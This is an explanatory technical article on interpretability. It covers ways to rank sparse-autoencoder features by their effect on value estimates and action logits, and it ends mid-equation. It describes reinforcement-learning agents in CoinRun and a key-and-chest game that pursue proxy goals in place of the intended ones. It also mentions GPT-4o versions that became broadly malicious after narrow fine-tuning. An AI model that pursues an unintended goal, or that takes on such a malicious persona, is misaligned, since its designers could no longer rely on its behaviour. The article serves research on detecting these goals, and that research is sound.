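# Ranking dictionary features by their effect on value estimates, rewards and actions

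## What is a goal feature, and why must thousands of features be narrowed down?

Feature ranking is a technique in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers called activations, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. Researchers therefore split a layer's activations into more recognisable components called features. This can produce thousands or millions of features, so researchers score each one, usually by how strongly it affects or accompanies some output, and closely study those with the highest scores.

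Most of the networks discussed here are agents, programs that choose one action after another in a game, a simulated robot or some other environment. An agent can learn to competently pursue an outcome that its designers never intended. If something inside the network represents that goal, a researcher would like to find it before the agent reaches a situation where the goal does harm. Loosely, a goal feature is a feature that represents the agent's goal. A more precise definition requires some terms from reinforcement learning and an experiment with a coin.

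### Policies, rewards and value estimates

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment pays a reward, which is often zero. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action given the observation. A neural network produces one number per action, the *action logits* $\ell_a$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

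$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

Action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 1 to only the logit for "jump" multiplies the odds of jumping, relative to any other action, by about 2.7.

The *return* from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent receives from then on:

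$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a common setting for the game described below, a reward of 1 that arrives 200 steps from now adds about 0.82 to the return.

Many agents have a second output, the *value head*, which estimates the return still to come. Researchers call such a network an actor-critic, where the policy is the actor and the value head is the critic. During training, the algorithm makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. During play, the agent samples actions from its policy without using the value estimate.

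*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes a network that takes in a 64-by-64-pixel image and ends in a layer of ten units, one for the value estimate and nine for the action logits. Both outputs depend on all the earlier layers. A feature in one of those shared layers may therefore affect the value estimate, the action logits, both or neither, so a ranking of features by their effect on one output need not resemble a ranking by their effect on the other.

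### The agent that ran past the coin

The game in that example is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a generated level and the coin is at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the agent dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

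Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* in 2022), used the game to test what goal such an agent had learned. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Then they tested it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still navigated competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, picking up the coin only when it happened to run into it.

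On the training levels, the agent collects the coin at the same moment it reaches the right-hand end. It earns the full reward whichever goal it pursues, so the reward record can't be used to tell the two goals apart. Reaching the end is a *proxy goal*, an outcome that coincided with reward in training and that the agent pursues in place of the intended one.

A success rate can hide this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline script that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the right, and the trained agent's small lead plausibly comes from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand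 wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

The failure depends on how uniform the training levels are. Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. As this percentage rose, agents missed the coin and went to the end in a smaller share of runs. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

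An agent that misses the coin might just be bad at the game, and a researcher has to rule that out before concluding that it has the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a direct check. On levels where the true and proxy goals require different behavior, the researcher also scores the agent with a reward function for the proxy goal that was not used in training. A low true return together with a high proxy return suggests that the agent is competent but has the wrong goal.

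A proxy goal can be an object rather than a place. In another of Koch and colleagues' environments, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each. During training, chests outnumbered keys two to one. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Keys themselves had never earned a reward, so searching that network only for features that respond to rewarded objects would miss this proxy goal.

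### Splitting a layer into features

All of this evidence concerns behaviour. To look for the goal inside the network, a researcher has to choose which parts to examine. Single units are often a poor choice because one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

An older way to get a small set of parts is non-negative matrix factorisation. Hilton and colleagues ran a few thousand observations through their CoinRun network and collected the activations of one layer with 32 channels. They arranged these as a matrix $A$ with a row for each image position in each observation and a column for each channel. The method then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to the original:

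$$A \approx WH$$

With 16 directions, $H$ has 16 rows, each a direction in channel space, and $W$ records how strongly each direction is present at each position. The researchers labelled each direction by hand after looking at the image patches that activated it most. One direction picked out coins, another long left-facing walls, and others buzzsaws and the ends of platforms, though the researchers put a question mark on the last label.

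Sixteen directions suit a game with a handful of object types. For larger networks researchers now mostly use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the standard form given by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

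$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is one *dictionary feature*, a direction in the layer's activation space, and $z_i$ measures how active it is on the input at hand. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a more recent language-model paper, uses the same definition. Written out, the original activation is

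$$x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the *SAE error term*, the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the activity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. About 7% of those features were dead, meaning they were never active in 10 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Without measures to prevent dead features, the share could reach 90%.

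The error term $\varepsilon$ can matter a good deal. When GPT-4 ran on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A small game network may fare better or worse. Ranking the dictionary's features leaves out whatever is in $\varepsilon$, which could include the agent's goal.

### Representing, predicting, driving

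Suppose the dictionary for a CoinRun agent contains a feature that is active whenever a coin is on the screen. The experiments show that a feature can relate to the coin in three quite different ways, so this activity alone is not enough to call the feature the goal.

A feature can *represent* the coin, meaning that it is active when the input contains a coin and inactive otherwise. The match is rarely exact. For example, the coin direction that Hilton and colleagues found also responds to a marker in the corner of the image that shows the agent is running right at full speed.

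A feature can *predict* reward. A coin feature does this if it tends to be active before a reward, and so does a wall feature, since coins and long walls both appear at the end of every ordinary level. The value head learns from such regularities and may come to rely on either feature. Koch and colleagues compared value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

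A feature can also *drive* actions, which means that changing its activity changes the action logits. The same researchers made the end wall permeable and watched what the agent did on reaching it. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. An agent that acted on that estimate would have stopped there or turned back, but in all 114 cases this one kept moving right, through the wall. Its actor and critic shared convolutional layers but had learned different proxies. In this agent, a feature for the wall could rank first by its effect on the value estimate and still have little effect on where the agent goes.

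A goal feature must drive actions, but other features drive actions too. A buzzsaw feature does, since an agent blind to buzzsaws runs into them, but the agent isn't pursuing buzzsaws. A feature that raised the logit for "right" would produce the correct behaviour on every training level, but it would be closer to a habit than to a goal. Distinguishing a habit from a goal requires situations where the same outcome calls for different actions. If a feature encodes the goal of reaching the coin, strengthening it should push the agent left when the coin is on the left and up when the coin is on a ledge.

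As a working definition, a goal feature is one whose activity shifts the agent's actions towards a particular outcome across many situations, including situations in which getting there takes different moves. Researchers who measure goals from behaviour also look across many situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then tested each agent's choices between every pair of 24 objects, using 276 environments with 100 episodes in each. They gave each object a score and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as a logistic function of the difference in scores. Scores fitted on part of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, although training had not required such consistency. Preferences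 from the first stage also persisted after training on a new target, so knowing the latest reward an agent learned from is not enough to tell what it pursues.

Consistent preferences make it reasonable to look for something stable inside the network, but they do not show that one feature holds it. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and they do not assume that the network represents the goal explicitly. The goal might be spread over dozens of features, each of which has little effect alone.

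No ranking score directly measures whether a feature meets the working definition of a goal feature. The effect on the value estimate shows how a feature changes the critic's prediction of future reward, and correlation with received reward shows whether the feature tends to be active before a reward. The effect on the action logits comes closest, but it usually describes one decision at a time, and a habit and a goal can look identical in a single decision. A ranking can therefore only provide a list of *candidate goal features* that are worth testing more closely.

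### Why not test them all?

Ranking is needed because testing every feature directly takes too much computation. The simplest causal test is *ablation*: set a feature to zero or to its average, run the network again and see how the output changes. For $m$ features and $N$ recorded states, this takes $m \times N$ forward passes, plus $N$ for the unaltered runs. Two million features and a thousand states would require two billion passes, or about 23 days at a thousand passes a second. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) report that two million features is the usual dictionary size in their work on language models at OpenAI, and that running a separate pass for every feature takes too much computation.

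Sparsity reduces the number of passes zero-ablation needs, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. If only 64 features are active in a state, zero-ablation needs 64 passes for that state instead of two million. This shortcut doesn't work for ablation to the average, which also changes inactive features, or for any test that switches a feature on.

It also helps little with the test that the definition requires, which runs over whole episodes. Brown and Young's measurements took 27,600 episodes per agent. Repeating them for each of two million features would take about 55 billion episodes per agent.

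Researchers therefore narrow the features down in stages. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of the language model GPT-4o that had turned broadly malicious after training on bad advice in a narrow domain. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, the researchers kept the 1,000 whose average activity had risen most over that training. They then added each of these to the model's activations in turn, graded the resulting answers and selected the ten that most strongly controlled the behaviour, including one that corresponds to a "toxic persona". These features concern a chat model's manner of answering, which is different from an agent's goal in a maze, but a search for goal features would narrow the candidates in the same way.

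The method's weak point is its quick first stage, which ranks features by how much their activity changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, two of the researchers behind that study, later pointed out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour, so this stage can discard the most important ones before anyone tests them. They instead ranked features by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each feature's causal effect. More of the top hundred features in the new ranking could steer the model towards or away from misaligned answers than in the old one.

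## How is a feature's effect on an output calculated?

A feature's effect on an output is the difference between the network's actual output and what it would have been with the feature at another strength. Researchers have to choose that strength, decide whether to run the altered network or only estimate its output, and decide whether to hold the other features fixed. These choices can change a feature's score from 0 to 1 for the same network in the same state.

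Let $F$ be the output as a single number, either the value estimate or the logit of one action minus the logit of another. The policy depends on the logits only through these differences. The decomposition is $a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$, where $a$ is the layer's activation vector, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $b$ is the offset (earlier written $x$, $z_i$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$). The rest of the network computes $F(a)$ from $a$.

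Now imagine a CoinRun agent with the value estimate

$$V = \min(1,\; c + w),$$

where $c$ is the strength of a coin feature and $w$ the strength of a feature for the long wall at the end of the level. Their directions are at right angles, and the error term is zero. At the end of an ordinary level both objects are in view, so $c = w = 1$ and $V = 1$. Either feature alone would be enough for that. One ReLU suffices to build this function, since $V = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - c - w)$.

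### Reading the effect off the weights

The calculation is simplest when the dictionary describes the last layer before a linear head. Such a head multiplies the activation by a weight vector $u$ and adds a constant $k$, so

$$F(a) = u\cdot a + k = k + u\cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(u\cdot d_i) + u\cdot\varepsilon.$$

Feature $i$ contributes exactly $f_i\,(u\cdot d_i)$. The dot product $u\cdot d_i$, called the *head alignment*, depends only on weights, so a researcher can compute it for the whole dictionary without running the network.

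For earlier layers, head alignment covers only the direct path to the head, which exists if the network adds a layer's output unchanged to the head's input. Language models do this, but a plain stack of convolutional layers does not. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that this direct effect is easy to compute for every component but misses any component that acts only through later ones.

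The coin and wall features have no direct path to $V$, because both go through the ReLU. Multiplying the weights together and ignoring the ReLU would give each feature an effect of 1, for a total of 2, although the estimate is only 1. The sizes would be wrong, but the signs would be right, since both features push the estimate up.

### Gradients, and what a feature could do

When other layers lie in between, calculus provides an estimate. Deleting feature $i$ moves the activation from $a$ to $a - f_i d_i$. If $\nabla F$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the activation, then to first order

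$$F(a - f_i d_i) \approx F(a) - f_i\, d_i\cdot\nabla F(a),$$

so the drop in $F$ is about $f_i\, d_i\cdot\nabla F$. This score is *gradient times activation*. It takes one forward pass, which gives the strengths, and one backward pass, which gives $\nabla F$. By the chain rule, as Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, note, the slope of $F$ in a feature's strength is just $d_i\cdot\nabla F$. A single multiplication by the decoder matrix therefore scores all the features at once, even if there are two million.

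At $c = w = 1$ the sum is 2, well past the point where $V$ stops rising, so both slopes and both scores are zero. The scores are correct for small changes, because turning either feature slightly up or down doesn't change $V$.

The slope $d_i\cdot\nabla F$ gives the effect of turning the feature up a little, whether or not it is active now, while the score also depends on how active the feature is. In a state with no coin and only a sliver of wall ($c = 0$ and $w = 0.3$), both slopes are 1, but gradient times activation gives 0 for the coin and 0.3 for the wall. The wall feature raised the estimate, whereas the coin feature would have raised it only if it had been active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the gradient for finding features to steer a model with, and attribution for finding the features behind an output the model produced. They therefore advise computing attribution on text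 that the model itself generated. For an agent, the counterpart would be states that its own policy reached.

Zero is a natural baseline for a feature that is usually off. For a feature that is active in almost every state it may be a poor one, since the network has rarely or never run without it. The alternative is to compare with the feature's average strength $\bar f_i$:

$$(f_i - \bar f_i)\; d_i\cdot\nabla F.$$

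This takes the same amount of computation once someone has collected the averages. An absent feature can now have an effect. If the coin feature averages 0.2, its effect in the state with only a sliver of wall is $-0.2$, because the estimate is lower than it would be with an average amount of coin.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a variant that doesn't use the encoder. They replace the strength $f_i$ with the projection $a\cdot d_i$, and $\bar f_i$ with the projection of the average activation. The two versions can differ because dictionary directions overlap. If a feature is inactive but its direction has a dot product of 0.2 with that of a neighbouring feature active at strength 5, the neighbour alone gives it a projection of 1. Their $F$ is also a loss, which falls as the completion becomes more probable, so their formula has a minus sign.

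### Integrated gradients

Both gradient scores rely on the slope at one point, and at $c = w = 1$ that point lies on a plateau. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. They applied this to pixels and words, but it works equally well for feature strengths. With $f$ for the list of all strengths and $f^0$ for the baseline,

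$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (f_i - f_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial f_i}\big(f^0 + t\,(f - f^0)\big)\,dt.$$

Along the line from a baseline of zero, the coin and wall features increase together, with $c = w = t$. The estimate rises as $2t$ until $t = 0.5$, then stays at 1. Its slope with respect to each feature is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each feature scores 0.5.

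The two scores add up to 1, the whole of $V$, and such a sum rule always holds. The rate at which $F$ changes along the line is $\sum_i (f_i - f_i^0)\,\partial F/\partial f_i$, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(f) - F(f^0).$$

With a real dictionary, a researcher also has to decide how to treat the error term $\varepsilon$. If it stays fixed along the line, the scores account for the difference between $F(a)$ and $F(b + \varepsilon)$. If it shrinks to zero along with the features, it gets its own score.

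Both features get credit under integrated gradients, and their scores add up to the total change in $V$. But each score of 0.5 is only a share of that change, and removing either feature alone doesn't lower $V$ by 0.5. The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the features' average strengths, 0.2 each, $V$ rises by only 0.6 and each feature scores 0.3.

The scores also depend on the features' strengths. If the wall feature had a strength of 3, the coin would score 0.25 and the wall 0.75, although either would still be enough alone. The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cost sharing, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch on. It would give each feature 0.5 in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar conflict for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3, where integrated gradients credit everything to $x_1$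 and the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. They call a preference for either method somewhat subjective.

They also argued that their method is the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable requirements, such as equal credit for inputs with identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. So the mathematics supports the sum rule, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the coin's true importance.

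In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over $N$ points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 points, and Marks and colleagues used 10. All the features of a layer can move together along one line, so they share the same passes. A researcher can also change one feature and hold the others fixed. The integral then equals the exact effect of changing that feature alone, which is 0 for the coin, but every component needs its own series of passes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that using ten points for every attention head (a component that moves information between words) would take about 25 GPU-days per task in language models with 8 billion parameters or more.

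### Running the altered network

Ablation replaces the estimate with an experiment. The researcher changes one feature's strength from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ and runs the later layers on

$$a' = a + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i.$$

Zero-ablation sets $f_i' = 0$, and mean-ablation sets $f_i'$ to the feature's average strength, $\bar f_i$. Resample ablation uses the feature's strength in another, randomly chosen state. The replacement is therefore always a strength the feature actually takes, but the result depends on which state is chosen, so a stable average requires several passes per feature.

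Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write ablations in this additive form because it leaves the error term in place. Feeding the network the autoencoder's reconstruction minus one feature would also remove $\varepsilon$, so the change from the original output would include the effect of losing $\varepsilon$. If losing $\varepsilon$ alone lowers the value estimate by 0.1, a feature that does nothing will appear to lower it by 0.1. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Marks and colleagues found that the error terms accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. They kept the errors as components with their own scores, and removing the errors from the model's main pathway severely disrupted the model.

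In the example, deleting the coin feature leaves $V = \min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, an effect of 0. Deleting the wall feature also has no effect. Deleting both lowers $V$ to 0, an effect of 1. The single and joint results are consistent because $V$ stays at 1 as long as either feature is present.

This is a problem for a ranking because two features that fully account for the value estimate would land at the bottom of the list, among features with no influence. Ablating them together would raise their rank, but there are too many combinations to test without knowing which ones matter. The 64 features active in a single state form 2,016 pairs, and a dictionary of two million features contains about two trillion.

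### Patching from a second input

*Activation patching* takes the replacement from a particular second input, which the researcher picks to differ from the first in some relevant way. Call the two inputs clean and corrupted, with activations $a$ and $\tilde a$ and strengths $f_i$ and $\tilde f_i$. In the *noising* form, the network runs on the clean input with one corrupted strength put in:

$$F(a) - F\big(a + (\tilde f_i - f_i)\,d_i\big).$$

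In the *denoising* form, it runs on the corrupted input with one clean strength put in:

$$F\big(\tilde a + (f_i - \tilde f_i)\,d_i\big) - F(\tilde a).$$

Suppose the corrupted input is a frame from the middle of the level, with neither coin nor wall, so that $\tilde c = \tilde w = 0$ and $V = 0$. Noising gives 0 for each feature, just like single ablation. Denoising gives 1 for each, because either feature alone raises the estimate to its maximum. Kramár and colleagues describe noising as roughly testing whether a component is necessary, and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient. If the value were high only when both objects were present, as with $V = \min(c, w)$, noising would give 1 for each feature and denoising would give 0.

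The choice of the second input matters just as much. Someone interested in the coin might pick a frame that lacks the coin but still shows the wall. Both forms then give 0, because the wall alone keeps $V$ at 1. The value estimates of Koch and colleagues' agent behaved this way. A coin feature in such an agent may still contribute to the estimate, but its effect appears only when the wall is absent too.

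Patching every feature takes a pass for each. *Attribution patching* is the linear estimate of the same quantities. For noising it is

$$(f_i - \tilde f_i)\; d_i\cdot\nabla F(a),$$

and for denoising the gradient comes from the corrupted run, $\nabla F(\tilde a)$. It is the mean-baseline formula with the second input's strength in place of the average. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the features. In the example, the slopes are 0 at the clean input and 1 at the corrupted one, so both estimates match real patching exactly.

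| Score | Coin | Wall | Passes per state (or pair of inputs), $m$ features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients from zero, $N$ points | 0.5 | 0.5 | about $N$ forward, $N$ backward |
| Zero-ablation, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | $m + 1$ forward |
| Zero-ablation of both | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | 2 forward |
| Activation patching, noising | 0 | 0 | $m + 2$ forward |
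| Activation patching, denoising | 1 | 1 | $m + 2$ forward |
| Attribution patching, noising | 0 | 0 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching, denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |

### From one state to many

To get one number per feature for a ranking, researchers average each feature's scores over many states. For example, three features might be scored by their effect on the logit for "jump" in 1,000 states. A buzzsaw feature raises the logit by 1 in half of the states and lowers it by 1 in the other half, depending on where the buzzsaw is. A ledge feature raises it by 0.3 in every state. A cloud feature has no real effect, but estimation errors scatter its scores around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5.

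The ordinary signed average misses the buzzsaw, whose positive and negative effects cancel to 0. It is 0.3 for the ledge and typically within 0.03 of zero for the cloud. If the researcher drops the signs before averaging, the averages are 1 for the buzzsaw, 0.3 for the ledge and about 0.4 for the cloud, so the cloud, which is pure noise, outranks the ledge's small but steady effect. Adding more states doesn't fix this, because the cloud's absolute average stays at about 0.4 even as its signed average shrinks.

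Published methods differ on whether to keep the sign of each effect when averaging. Kramár and colleagues drop the sign for each pair of inputs before averaging, so that opposite effects don't cancel. Marks and colleagues average the signed effects, then keep the features whose average is far from zero in either direction. With action logits, a signed average can hide features that represent goals. A goal feature favours different moves in different states, so its average effect on the logit for "right" may be close to zero, while a feature for a habit of moving right would have a large one.

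Averaging can also understate the effect of rarely active features. Suppose a feature has strength 10 in 1% of states, where the slope is 0.5, and is inactive elsewhere, where the slope is 0. Multiplying strength by slope in each state and then averaging gives 0.05. Multiplying the average strength (0.1) by the average slope (0.005) gives 0.0005, which is 100 times too small. The difference is the covariance between strength and slope, and Guo and colleagues show that it can exceed the product of the averages for rarely active features. Even the correct average of 0.05 is small for a feature that has an effect of 5 whenever it is active, so a feature that matters only in rare states can rank low under any average over all states.

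### When the linear estimate is wrong

With the coin and wall together, the gradient score of 0 correctly estimated the effect of single ablation. The estimate is wrong when there is no wall and the coin feature is twice as strong ($c = 2$ and $w = 0$). Deleting the coin feature then lowers $V$ from 1 to 0, but the slope at $c = 2$ is still zero, so the estimated effect is 0 when the true effect is 1. This is called *saturation*, and Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-variable version of the same function to argue against plain gradients. The gradient can also overestimate an effect. If $c$ rises from 0 to 3 in an empty frame, the linear estimate is 3, but $V$ can't rise by more than 1.

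Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic study of such errors in attribution patching, using Pythia language models of up to 12 billion parameters. They scored neurons and parts of attention heads, not dictionary features. They found saturation in attention, where a softmax sets how much weight each earlier word gets. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, the slope is almost zero, even if a different input would change the weight completely. To correct for this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the linear estimate only for what comes after it, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

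The other failure Kramár and colleagues found was *cancellation*, which can occur when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is $+1.00$ and the indirect effect is $-0.90$, so the true total is $0.10$. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too large, it becomes $-0.99$, and the estimated total falls to $0.01$. Kramár and colleagues address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer.

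They worried less about scores that are too high, because a researcher who works down the ranking and actually patches the top components will soon find these errors. A component whose score is wrongly low would never be tested this way, so they also suggested patching random subsets of the remaining components, which puts a statistical limit on the size of any effect the ranking has missed.

Marks and colleagues checked the linear estimate on dictionary features in Pythia-70M. The estimate was generally accurate but too low for some features near the start of the network, where many nonlinear layers remain before the output. Integrated gradients with ten points came considerably closer to the true effects.

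Later work has tried to get the same accuracy with less computation. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes only the backward pass, following an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. Many language models use a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The modified backward pass treats this factor as a constant, along with the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation step. The method needs the same passes as attribution patching. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, the correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. The gains were smaller for attention layers. On dictionary features in Pythia-70M, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten points. *RelP* uses the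 noising form, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the denoising form, which takes the modified gradient on the corrupted input.

Relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, a theoretical drawback that Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised. It may also offer little improvement over the ordinary gradient for game agents. A ReLU multiplies its input by exactly 0 or 1, so treating that factor as a constant changes nothing, and the simplest rules give the ordinary gradient for a network of linear layers and ReLUs. With $c = 2$ and no wall, the score is still 0.

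Zhang and Wang derive the size of the error. If patching shifts a component's activation by $\delta$, then

$$\text{true effect} - \text{linear estimate} = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output. They found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component, and that corrections based only on the component's own nonlinearity made matters worse. An extra backward pass per component gives the quadratic term. Divided by the size of the linear estimate, this term also serves as a warning, since a ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, one attention head that ranked 7th by real patching came only 27th by attribution patching, which put its effect 4.4 times too low. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

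The correction can overshoot when $\delta$ is large. In one of Zhang and Wang's test cases, it raised the average error for the most important heads from 22% to 47%, while splitting the shift into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. Small steps also help on a plateau, where the second derivatives are zero and so the quadratic term is too. If $c$ goes from 2 to 0 in five equal steps, the first three start on the flat part and the last two on the slope, giving an estimated effect of 0.8 against a true effect of 1.

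The linear estimate can also be inaccurate for large changes to dictionary features. In Guo and colleagues' language-model experiments, it broke down for most features once they pushed a feature to five times its highest observed strength. Its accuracy for smaller changes matters for the comparison with rankings by received reward. However, these corrections are all meant to bring the estimate closer to the true effect of changing one component. When the coin and wall are both in view, that effect is 0, so even a perfect estimate would rank both features last.

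## What does ranking by the value estimate bring up?

Ranking by the value estimate mostly brings up whatever predicts success or failure. In CoinRun, that means coins, enemies, buzzsaws and the scenery at the end of a level. The agent's goal may also appear, but only if the value head and the policy rely on the same features. Hilton and colleagues studied CoinRun in 2020 using a factorisation with a handful of directions rather than a sparse autoencoder. But they chose those directions by their effect on the value estimate, then tested two of them by editing the network.

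### Factorising attributions

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent for about 2 billion steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The trained agent failed about one level in 200. It has no memory, so each value estimate depends on a single image. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so the value head in effect estimates the probability of completing the level, discounted for the time that will take. The researchers therefore express the estimate as a percentage.

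The network has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. The original design had twelve convolutional layers and connections that let information skip layers. Hilton and colleagues removed these connections and cut the number of layers, which concentrated the object features in the third convolutional layer, called 2b. They found features in other layers much harder to interpret.

They applied integrated gradients to layer 2b, with a baseline of zero and ten points along the path. This gives each channel, at each position in the image, a share of the difference between the actual value estimate and the one the network would give if all the layer's activations were zero. A positive share is "good news" about the agent's chances and a negative share is "bad news".

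The next step was to factorise these attributions instead of the activations. Let $S$ be the matrix of attributions, laid out like the activation matrix $A$ in the earlier factorisation. Non-negative factorisation can't handle negative entries, so the researchers separated the good news from the bad and stacked the two parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \max(S,\,0) \\ \max(-S,\,0) \end{pmatrix} \approx WH$$

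Each row of $H$ is still a direction in channel space, but the directions now depend on how channels affect the value estimate. A factorisation with few directions uses them to fit the largest entries. A channel that responds strongly to the edge of the screen has large activations, so factorising activations may well give it a direction. If that channel has almost no effect on the value estimate, its attributions are close to zero, and factorising attributions doesn't give it one.

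The first four directions from the activations represented short left-facing walls, the velocity marker or left edge of the screen, long left-facing walls, and the left ends of platforms. Factorising attributions into four directions instead gave buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. With either method, most directions lay close to a single channel, so the procedure is nearly the same as picking the few channels that matter most to the value estimate. In one example frame, ten combinations of direction and position made up more than 80% of the total absolute attribution.

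### Sudden jumps in the value estimate

Hilton and colleagues also used these directions to explain errors. They searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had implied, which can mean the estimate was wrong.

At one such moment, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when the network's coin direction responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the buzzsaw direction responded to the agent, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the misread agent had a larger effect.

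These cases are good evidence that the directions affect the value estimate as their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence about the directions' effect on actions, since both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

In the buzzsaw frame, most directions had large positive and negative attributions at once, and a significant part of the attribution lay outside all of the directions. That leftover part plays the same role as the SAE error term. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the directions fit this frame poorly because the factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames have little influence on which directions it finds. This matters because a search for proxy goals is often about how an agent behaves in unusual situations, where the short list of directions can be incomplete.

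### Blinding the agent to a buzzsaw

To test the labels, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer use a chosen direction. If $v$ is the direction, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

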